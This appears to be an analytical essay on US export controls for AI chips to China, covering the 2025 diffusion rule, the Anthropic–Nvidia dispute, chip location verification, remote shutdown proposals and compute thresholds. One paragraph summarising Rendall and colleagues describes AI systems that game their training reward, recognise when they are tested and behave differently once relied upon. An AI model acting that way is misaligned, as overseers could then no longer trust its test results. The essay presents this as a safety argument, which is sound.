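In his 2026 essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo objects that the yard was never small. In 2022, BIS drew its line for advanced chip factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, when the leading factories were already working at 7 and 5. Triolo is a partner at a consultancy and handles its China work, so he has a professional interest in open trade, but the numbers are easy to check. They are a stronger objection to the "small yard" description than to the policy, because one would expect a line well behind the frontier if the aim is the largest possible lead.

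### Eight descriptions of one problem

Reports of smuggling, the shortage of chips and the 2025 trade talks with Beijing each gave rise to another frame. Making American chips the world's standard was official policy before Trump returned to office. The Biden White House's fact sheet on the AI diffusion rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

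| Frame | Early clear statement | Main users | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying China's military | Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | Biden's officials, Republican critics of China | Refuse any sale that could help the armed forces |
| As large a lead as possible | Sullivan, September 2022 | Former Biden officials, Anthropic | Limit China's total compute, including older chips |
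| Small yard, high fence | Think tanks, then Sullivan, October 2022 | Biden's White House | Control a few technologies strictly and trade freely in the rest |
| Compute as a way to govern dangerous AI | Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Safety-motivated researchers | Track large clusters, set compute thresholds, build limits into chips |
| Stopping smuggling | CNAS papers, 2024 and 2025 | CNAS, David Feith, supporters of the Chip Security Act | Location verification, more enforcement staff |
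| American buyers first | The letter against H20 sales, July 2025 | Jim Banks, Amazon, Microsoft | Give American customers priority |
| American chips as the world standard | White House, January 2025 | Nvidia, David Sacks, ITIF | Sell widely |
| Controls as a bargaining chip | Howard Lutnick, July 2025 | The second Trump administration | Tighten or relax in exchange for concessions |

The dates mark early plain statements of these views, most of which people already held. Few people used only one frame. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said countries compete to spread their AI around the world as well as to build the best models. Nvidia makes much the same point when it argues for selling more chips.

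Supporters and opponents of chip controls also chose analogies that assumed their conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling the H200 to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that commercial chip sales were no more of a threat than jetliners and pickup trucks. These comparisons imply either a ban or no controls, but AI chips fall somewhere between nuclear weapons and pickup trucks, so officials have to decide how many China may have and how advanced they may be.

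### The AI diffusion rule

The diffusion rule of January 2025 combined most of these frames and divided the people who had used them. It sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy chips with few limits, China and other adversaries faced strict controls, and all other countries were in a middle tier with caps. According to ITIF, the middle tier contained 120 countries. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) pointed out that they included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

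A buyer in the middle tier had several ways to get chips, which the White House set out in its fact sheet:

| Route | Limit, in advanced GPUs |
|---|---|
| Small order | About 1,700, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
| Ordinary large orders | 50,000 for the whole country |
| Ordinary large orders, if the government signs a security agreement with Washington | 100,000 for the whole country |
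| Company with "national" trusted status | 320,000 over two years |
| Company from an allied country with "universal" trusted status | Up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity |

The White House described sales to the 18 allies as unrestricted, which was nearly true. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each allied buyer had to certify once that it wouldn't pass the chips on without permission, and promise not to rent them to companies based outside the allied group for training the most advanced closed models.

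Officials capped chip sales to countries like Poland mainly because they worried the chips would be diverted to China. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that by the end of 2024 both parties saw diversion as the biggest risk. He added that the more American technology is abroad, the more of it is likely to reach China, but that tighter limits leave gaps Chinese companies could fill.

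The White House wanted the rule to prevent diversion and to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States. Harithas (2025), at CSIS, noted that the rule determined who could import chips, where buyers could put them and how they had to secure them. A government concerned only with smuggling could have focused on inspections and resale. A cap on a friendly country's total chips makes more sense if the government also wants the largest data centres on American soil.

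That mixture helped the rule's opponents, who could say that it wasn't really about China. Nvidia did so in its January statement, calling the rule's anti-China purpose a disguise and complaining that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), published before the rule came out, dismissed the security worries as "highly hypothetical". Oracle rents out computing power around the world, so the caps would have limited where it could build.

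ITIF made a less self-interested version of this argument. It wanted Western companies to build the digital infrastructure of Africa, Europe, Southeast Asia and the Americas, so that in ten years those regions would depend far less on China. Capping chip sales to them works directly against that goal.

### Anthropic's support and the lobsters

In April 2025, Anthropic argued for a stricter rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which it sent to the Commerce Department. The company argued that the abilities of AI systems depend heavily on compute, and that American chips keep improving while countries under the controls must use chips below a fixed limit. It estimated that by 2027 those countries could face training costs ten times as high.

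Anthropic argued that earlier controls had worked, citing a finding by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold each year, and Chinese labs only threefold. But the Chinese slowdown began nearly a year before the October 2022 controls, so the controls can't have started it, though they may well have prolonged it.

Anthropic proposed allowing middle-tier countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements with Washington, increasing BIS's enforcement funding, and lowering the limit on small orders. It put the value of 1,700 chips at about $40 million and warned that smugglers could place repeated orders just below the limit. The legal text partly guarded against this by applying the limit to everything a final buyer received in a calendar year. A smuggler would have needed several buyers, though shell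 companies make that fairly easy.

The public argument was mostly about smuggling. Anthropic wrote in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a post announcing the comment, that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled*. It also in effect accused Anthropic of trying to win by manipulating regulators, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025).

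Both smuggling cases were real. In 2022 a woman carried 200 CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, in a false belly, and in 2023 two men tried to bring GPUs into China alongside lobsters. But Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Chips Have Been Smuggled to China Through Live Lobsters* describes such incidents as mostly involving consumer PC hardware. The two cases were poor evidence about the smuggling of data centre chips, and CPUs aren't AI chips.

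In the same paragraph, Anthropic cited stronger evidence, including documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars and Chinese companies that kept setting up shell companies abroad. Nvidia's joke about lobsters didn't address that evidence. The lobster example made the smuggling argument memorable but also easy to ridicule. Nvidia maintained that there was no evidence of diversion until Huang gave up that position under oath nineteen months later.

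### Sacks's case and the withdrawal

David Sacks attacked the diffusion rule but accepted the concern about smuggling. In his May 2025 post, he agreed that the government must take "aggressive steps" to stop diversion to China, according to The Wire China. He objected to letting that goal block sales to buyers elsewhere who met reasonable security conditions. This was shrewd because a supporter of controls on China could agree with him and still want the rule gone.

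The Commerce Department announced the withdrawal five days later. It told its staff not to enforce the rule's requirements, which companies were due to follow from 15 May, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Public comments were also due on 15 May, so the department made its decision before the comment period ended. The official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists 67 comments.

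Sacks's argument depends heavily on whether a buyer whom Washington refused could have bought Chinese chips instead. The administration's own officials disagreed. In June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed at home. In August, Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. If Lutnick's figure was right, a data centre in Malaysia had no Chinese alternative in 2025, and the harm from the caps was some years away. Sacks could still answer that customers choose suppliers for the long term, and that a country that comes to distrust American supply will look elsewhere as soon as it can.

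### Which frames officials adopted

Sacks and his co-signers wrote in the introduction to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 that American AI, from chips to applications, should become "the gold standard for AI worldwide", as quoted in The Wire China. Biden's officials had expressed a similar goal with the phrase "American rails", but they used their language to justify caps on exports, while Trump's officials used theirs to promote exports.

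The Action Plan did not apply that language to China, where it kept Biden's controls. Michael Kratsios said that month that the best chips should stay out of China, though "we're not necessarily cutting everything off". On paper, the administration had one frame for China and another for other countries. The approval of the H200 in December made that division less clear.

In Congress, the requirements that each bill would create reflect how its sponsors framed the case for chip controls. The GAIN AI Act puts American buyers first, and the Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The AI OVERWATCH Act combines two frames, since its arms-sale procedure treats chips somewhat like weapons and its supply certificate protects American buyers. The SAFE Chips Act responds to the framing of controls as a bargaining chip by temporarily keeping existing limits out of trade deals.

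Despite the last bill's name, none of these duties concerns how a developer trains or tests a model.

The safety frame had the least success in chip policy. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which included a compute threshold, and among the export rules only the diffusion rule came close to adopting the frame. At the start of its explanation of that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. The 2022 rule had focused on one government, while this passage also covered criminals and terrorists anywhere. The passage was still about misuse and did not mention the possibility of losing control of an AI system.

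Concern about misuse doesn't seem to have determined what the rule controlled, either. BIS required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. A non-expert seeking help with a pathogen could get an open model far more easily. The exemption has reasonable explanations, including that a licence can't recall a file that is already public. But officials concerned mainly about misuse by amateurs would probably have started with the models amateurs could get.

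In its comment, Anthropic made the case about China before the case about safety. It first warned that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage. It then reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon, while still making critical errors. It also cited the 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, the fullest argument for governing AI through compute, for a statistic on how fast training compute has grown. Leading with China was probably sensible in a comment addressed to the Trump administration. Anthropic again focused on the contest between democracies and authoritarian states in a later policy paper, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

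The Trump administration accepted part of the safety argument, but as a reason for testing models. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's focus on safety testing and separately asked for strict export controls.

### Was the military reason a "nice lie"?

Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Action Plan, left the administration in August 2025 and then questioned the main official reason for the controls. He told The Wire China that stopping the Chinese military from using advanced AI was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves." He said China's armed forces would use AI whether or not Washington allowed H20 sales, and that the controls' real target was ordinary business and consumer use.

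Ball is probably right that a ban can't keep chips away from China's military. If smugglers brought in anything like CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, the military could get the few thousand it might need for a project. The ban mostly limits China's total compute.

The purpose could still be military, because total compute also affects who can build the strongest models, and those models may matter in a war. Sullivan, who wasn't replying to Ball, told the same magazine that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender. The disagreement is largely about whether armed forces gain most from having the best models or from making good use of adequate ones. If adequate models are enough, the controls do little harm to China's military and a good deal to its economy, as Ball suggests.

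American law doesn't separate the two purposes as neatly as Ball does. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted the 2018 export control act, under which national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. An official who wants to stay ahead economically can therefore truthfully call that national security. But according to Triolo, Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at BIS, holds that Congress and the agencies did not design export controls to preserve American technological dominance. The military reason also had real supporters outside the United States. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan adopted its controls mainly to keep China from developing military AI, though it was obviously following America.

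Triolo also sorts the reasons in BIS documents over the past decade into three groups: denying adversaries military and surveillance technology, preserving American advantages, and building a global technology system around trusted suppliers. This is one expert's reading in an essay critical of the controls, not a text analysis with a defined sample and a fixed coding method that others could repeat.

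Triolo's reading and The Wire China's interviews can't show that a frame changed anyone's mind, but a survey experiment could. Researchers might tell some congressional staff that a chip sale would help China's army and others that it would leave American companies short of chips, then compare how many in each group opposed the sale.

The best available evidence is what officials did when their frames conflicted. Sullivan thought strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", but the Trump administration negotiated over them, for money with the H20 and for rare earths with chip design software. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such reversals leave allies unable to plan, because they can't tell which American policy to match.

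The trade for rare earths may not prove that economic interests came first. According to Triolo, all American missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets, so an official could have eased some chip controls on China to protect America's own weapons.

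## Where safety-motivated and security-motivated groups agree and clash

Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren opened the December 2026 hearing on Nvidia with different views of AI. Scott, the Republican chairman, said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that sitting it out was not an option. Warren, the senior Democrat, promised to fight in the next Congress to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. But she added that she had never met an American of either party who would let China's military use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

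A senator who wants the United States to win the AI race and one who wants to slow the race down can both vote to keep chips out of China. Much of the coalition for chip controls shares a policy but not a goal. This makes the coalition broad, but its members may split as soon as the debate turns from China's computing power to America's.

### From premise to policy

The security-motivated argument is that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, that China's government would use that power against American interests, and that compute is one of the few things Chinese developers lack. On this view, the United States should deny China the chips and the machines that make them. If the US lead is what matters, rules on American companies also need a very strong justification, because anything that slows those companies shrinks the lead.

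*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a recent version of the safety-motivated argument, which starts with the technology. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers learn from training what a system does but very little about why, so a system that behaves well in tests might behave differently once people rely on it. Current systems can often tell when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reassuring. If a system far more capable than people had a goal that conflicted with ours, it could do enormous harm without hating anyone.

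Safety-motivated groups argue that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, that capability has depended heavily on compute, and that officials can see large amounts of compute. They conclude that governments should know who runs the biggest clusters, test the strongest models and be able to stop a dangerous training run. This argument doesn't depend on China and applies equally to a data centre in Texas.

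That data centre is a fairly good way to tell the two positions apart. Someone who cares only about China's progress will want to know whether the chips stay in Texas, while someone worried about losing control of AI will also want to know what the owner is training.

Many people have both safety and security concerns. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call export controls a "sturdy backbone" for limiting the spread of AI chips, as with the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. They also want chips that lock themselves if someone tampers with them.

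### Agreement without a shared theory

Legal scholars use the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached such an agreement on a list of rights. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggested that AI policy could work the same way. They wanted to reconcile researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with those worried about very powerful future systems.

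They thought the approach suited urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon. The chip debate seems to fit this description. Nobody will establish in the next year or two whether a Chinese lead or an uncontrollable AI is the greater danger, and Washington can't easily recall a chip after delivery.

Stix and Maas also warned that an agreement of this kind is brittle, because the parties don't know in advance which question will break it. It is a stopgap, they cautioned, and a quick deal on one policy may end the conversation that would have led to a better one. If the wording is loose, the parties may be agreeing only on a slogan.

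Stix and Maas also feared that people who talked about AI as an arms race would organise faster than everyone else and fix that description in officials' minds. A safety-motivated group in the chip coalition may get chip controls by warning about Chinese power, but it also helps to spread that description.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification is the best example of a project both sides can share, partly because it is too specific to be a slogan.

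Advanced AI chips already carry a unique cryptographic key that lets each one prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain how the key could also help to show a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place, which they call a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip answers using its key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

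d ≤ c × t / 2

d is the distance, t is the round-trip time, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 over ordinary fibre-optic cable, where light travels more slowly.

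Several landmarks can narrow the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes turning each delay into an estimated distance and then triangulating. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, but not always near a border.

A fast answer proves that a chip is close, but a slow one proves very little, because the message may have taken a long route or the owner may have added a delay. An owner could also use private cables to make a chip look nearer than it would over the internet, although no signal travels faster than light. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements. A chip in a warehouse or on a ship can't answer.

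Avellar and Grunewald think the check would still be useful despite these problems, because it would make smuggling slower and more expensive. They estimate that the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At $25,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy 500 H200s.

The alternatives also have problems. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they fooled inspectors with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A replica has no cryptographic key, so it couldn't respond to a landmark server's location check. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy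 within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had diverted chips from Johor to Shenzhen would struggle to meet that deadline.

Security-motivated officials want these checks because they catch diversion. The checks might also make it safer to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia, so officials who want wide sales outside China have a reason to support them too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, detect resale through other countries and stop Chinese companies from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls don't give officials those abilities.

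Safety-motivated researchers are also interested in using the same checks to monitor international agreements on AI. Avellar and Grunewald note that this could one day be possible, and that export enforcement would be a chance to try the checks out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes location tracking among its verification methods.

A treaty would need better technology than export enforcement, though, because export officers need only discourage smugglers, while a treaty would have to withstand cheating by a government with its own chip engineers. That may be why the 2025 catalogue of treaty methods estimates that location tracking by timed signals would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald expect it to take only about one. The catalogue also warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware probably isn't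 secure enough.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Timed replies would have a similar weakness, because they would cover only chips that someone had registered and equipped for them. They would miss the chips Huawei makes for Chinese data centres, which a treaty with China would most need to cover.

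### Chipmakers' objections and the kill switch

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia privately told him that chip-tracking mandates were feasible. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill. He said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine.

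Nvidia's own products provide better evidence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of chips, for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, far fewer than the US government has approved for sale to China alone.

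Fleet Intelligence is also less intrusive than the arrangement Avellar and Grunewald describe. Nvidia presents it as a way for customers to verify where their products are for BIS audits, whereas a landmark network could query the chip directly. Smugglers have no reason to opt in to a customer tool. The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily close this gap. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, companies' own attestations or location signals, and a system built on attestations would cost little but catch few determined smugglers.

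The security objection is more serious. A channel that lets a regulator contact a chip might also help a hacker or a hostile intelligence service. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible backdoors, so suspicion could cost the company sales even if nobody found a flaw. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that when Nvidia introduced its location software in December 2025, it said there was no "kill switch".

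This objection is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. An attacker who broke into a shutdown system could turn data centres off, whereas breaking into a location system could reveal where they are, which matters for military ones.

Remote shutdown has supporters. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, proposed that advanced chips carry security features to check compliance with export controls and perhaps to shut chips down remotely in an emergency. The best summary of this and similar proposals is in a hostile Chinese commentary, *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (roughly, "Behind the Nvidia hearing, the Anthropic faction's five-year hunt"), by Sleepy (2026), who adds that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board at the time.

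Other proposals would have much the same effect without a command to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests periodic authorisation, much like the renewable chip licences proposed in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* mentions chips that detect their location and restrict their own operation in a country under export controls. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

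Security-motivated groups have reasons both to support and to oppose a kill switch for AI chips. Being able to disable a smuggled cluster in China would be very useful to them. But allies would have to trust Washington with the switch, and Washington has recently traded chip permissions for money and minerals. Chatham House already advises America's partners to be careful about relying on AI technology they don't control. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's handbrake. The comparison is fair up to a point, but many car owners accept a tracking device that helps the police find a stolen car.

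### Limits at home

Location checks mainly affect exporters and foreign buyers, while compute thresholds affect the companies that train models, the strongest of which are American.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two thresholds in Joe Biden's 2023 order, one of 10^26 operations for training a model and one for data centres. The second applied to data centres that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, a data centre of that size would reach the model threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days.

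The order only required developers to provide information, while the European Union's AI Act imposes more duties at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

After Donald Trump revoked the American order, his administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Congress's U.S.-China commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". That phrase covers both deregulation at home and controls on China, and it shows why a company can like the controls when they come with deregulation.

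The argument that domestic limits help China is much weaker against a reporting requirement than against a licensing requirement. A developer with 100,000 H100s can spare staff to file reports, but a regulator that took six months to approve each large training run could seriously damage the US lead.

But the claim is also in tension with what the same people say about chip controls. David Feith gave senators an estimate that puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips at a tiny fraction of the American total. If that is right, American developers have time for some weeks of testing. If the lead is too small for that, the controls have achieved less than their supporters say. Security advocates can reasonably reply that Chinese developers make up ground with cleverer methods and copied outputs, so a big lead in chips could still mean a small lead in models. But if so, chips matter less.

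The chip bills that advanced in 2026 avoided the dispute because they did not restrict training, so Scott and Warren could both support that kind of measure. Foster's planned bill might not avoid it. If operating licences applied to chips in American data centres as well as exported ones, they would in effect be a domestic control, and some of the Republicans who voted for location checks would probably object.

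Thresholds also have a technical weakness. Caputo argues that they are based on the assumption that developers improve models mainly through larger pretraining runs, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. By early 2025, developers were also improving models through "reasoning", which uses more compute when a model answers a question. A model could therefore stay under 10^26 operations in training and still become much more capable in use. Lawmakers could count more kinds of compute, but compute used to answer users is hard to describe as training.

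Caputo's argument applies to export controls too, since they rest on the same belief that compute determines what a developer can build. Chatham House makes this case against chip controls, citing DeepSeek, and then recommends adding compute thresholds, limits on what people may ask advanced models to do, and checks on who uses them through the cloud. Thresholds have the same weakness it finds in chip controls, so most of the added protection would have to come from the other two measures.

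### Does keeping chips from China feed a race?

Some safety researchers disagree with their allies about chips as well as domestic rules. Rendall and colleagues think it is dangerous to treat AI as a race. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also lead to war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so they might misjudge who is ahead, and a country that expected to fall permanently behind might be tempted to attack first. China's claim to Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to that danger. Developers in a hurry also neglect safety, and people could lose control of the technology whichever country is ahead.

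They say that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that Washington should avoid provoking it. Chip controls could do that. An official in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that a race was on after Jake Sullivan's 2022 speech about keeping the largest possible lead and the chip rules that followed.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible side effects of export controls as research questions: they may antagonise China, push allies away, teach Chinese developers to do more with less, and encourage China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese chip industry would be a particular problem for safety, because the United States can't put monitoring features into chips that Huawei designs. Anyone hoping for a verifiable treaty with Beijing therefore has a reason to want Chinese data centres to run on American chips. CSET's early papers had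 a similar aim, though mostly for security reasons.

Supporters of controls reply that a comfortable lead gives a developer time to stop and fix a safety problem, which it would hesitate to do if a rival were a few weeks behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined in a 2024 essay that democracies would use their control of the supply chain to block or delay their adversaries' access to chips.

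This reply works only if the American lead is longer than the time needed to fix a serious safety problem. Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and a fix would take six months. They could stop, fix the problem and still be six months ahead. With a three-month lead, stopping would put them three months behind. Chip controls that stretched the lead from three months to twelve would let them fix the problem without falling behind.

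But that assumes American developers stop together. If the top three are a month or two apart, one that stops alone for six months will fall behind the other two, however large the lead over China is. Using a national lead to be more cautious probably requires a law or agreement that binds all of them, and many security advocates reject domestic limits of that sort. So safety-motivated people who back chip controls to buy time also need a second policy, which some of their allies on chip controls will oppose.

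*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a related complaint that governments accept "permanent risks for temporary benefits" when they give up safety oversight for a temporary lead.

The objectors' case also has a gap, because they have little evidence that Beijing would cooperate on safety if Washington sold it more chips. Washington approved large sales in 2026, and Beijing responded by restricting imports. This is a poor test, because the Trump administration was asking for money and trade concessions, not safety measures.

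A few proposals try to combine both approaches. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining domestic rules for developers with an international agency, a joint project among allies and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is a demanding model because it promised access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and the United States has so far made China no comparable promise under its chip controls.

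Others want development of the most powerful systems to stop. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, argued in an essay that people should choose not to build superhuman general-purpose AI. Chip controls on China would achieve at best a small part of that goal.

### Who stands where

The labels in the table reflect the reasons people have given in public, which may not be their only ones.

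| Measure | In favour | Against or doubtful | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping advanced chip exports to China | Tim Scott (security), Elizabeth Warren (security, though she also wants limits at home) | Nvidia, though it says it will accept limits that Congress sets | Hendrix; Nvidia |
| Compulsory location verification | Bill Foster (security), Avellar and Grunewald (security and safety) | Semiconductor Industry Association | Newsroom America; Avellar and Grunewald |
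| Remote shutdown | Luke Muehlhauser, for emergencies (safety) | Nvidia | Sleepy; Mujtaba |
| Compute thresholds for domestic developers | Joe Biden, the European Union (mainly safety) | Donald Trump; Caputo doubts that they will keep working | Caputo |
| Licences for large training runs | Muehlhauser, for the clusters that would run them (safety) | The Trump administration, as part of its general opposition to "regulatory barriers" | Sleepy; Rendall and colleagues |
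| Agreements with China on AI safety | Rendall and colleagues (safety) | Scott speaks of a race with one winner, but did not discuss agreements | Rendall and colleagues; Hendrix |
| A halt to frontier training | Anthony Aguirre, for superhuman general-purpose AI (safety) | Scott | Rendall and colleagues; Hendrix |

The second column lists no security-motivated names after location verification, which is roughly where the burden moves from foreign buyers to American developers.

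### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some critics think these public reasons matter less than money. Their suspicion fits a pattern the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983, using laws in the American South that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was a sin, which gave politicians a respectable reason for the law. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, never needed to meet the Baptists, but they also wanted the bans to last because they profited from having no legal competition on Sundays.

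Sleepy applies the model to chip controls and concludes that Anthropic is both Baptist and bootlegger. The moral half is its stated concern about national security and dangerous AI. On the commercial side, Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models, and in February 2026 it accused several Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs. It also buys heavily from Nvidia's rivals. Sleepy reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google, both of which design their own AI chips and own more than a tenth of Anthropic. Sending fewer chips to China would also leave more for American buyers.

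The model fits Anthropic in that the company has a moral argument and stands to gain. But almost any company that supports a rule will pass that test. A harder test is whether a company's support follows its financial interests when they conflict with its moral argument.

The evidence is mixed but leans against a purely commercial explanation for Anthropic's support of chip export controls. In November 2025 Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Nvidia systems on Microsoft's cloud. Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, urged senators to keep Nvidia's H200 chip out of China. A company guided only by the interests of its suppliers and investors would probably have kept quiet for a while. But Nvidia was one of several investors, and Anthropic may have judged that Nvidia needed its business anyway.

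In September 2025 Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, wherever they were based. It must have lost some customers, but the ban made the model harder to copy.

Anthropic's position on chip exports also seems to be older than its strongest commercial reason for holding it. Sleepy, citing a 2026 book by the journalist Kevin Roose, says that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark wrote a memo in 2021 recommending limits on exports of Nvidia GPUs to China. Anthropic was founded that year and had no chatbot on sale for a Chinese company to undercut. The belief could still have become more convenient over time, and people tend to scrutinize their convenient beliefs less.

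Anthropic has answered its critics by defending its motives. When Nvidia accused it in 2025 of trying to win by manipulating regulators, Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interests. Huang charged that Amodei wanted to control the whole industry, which Amodei called an outrageous lie. Both replies may be true, but they don't answer Yandle's point that a sincere believer can still profit. Nor can critics show that selling chips to China is safe by pointing to Anthropic's gains.

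Sleepy goes further and puts Anthropic at the centre of a faction behind nearly every restriction on Nvidia in five years. Many of the connections are real, but the account gives little weight to people who wanted controls for their own reasons. Some of them, including officials in Trump's first administration, acted before Anthropic existed.

Yandle's model fits opponents of chip export controls at least as well. Nvidia is the obvious bootlegger, given what it could earn in China. The Baptists sincerely believe that wide sales keep the world on American technology, or that controls hurt innovation. ITIF may be one of them, despite its corporate supporters. Researchers who oppose an AI race are harder to classify. Rendall and colleagues have no evident stake in Nvidia's sales, and they want more safety regulation, which Nvidia's allies in the White House mostly don't. A chipmaker could still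 quote their warning about provoking China and omit their support for regulation.

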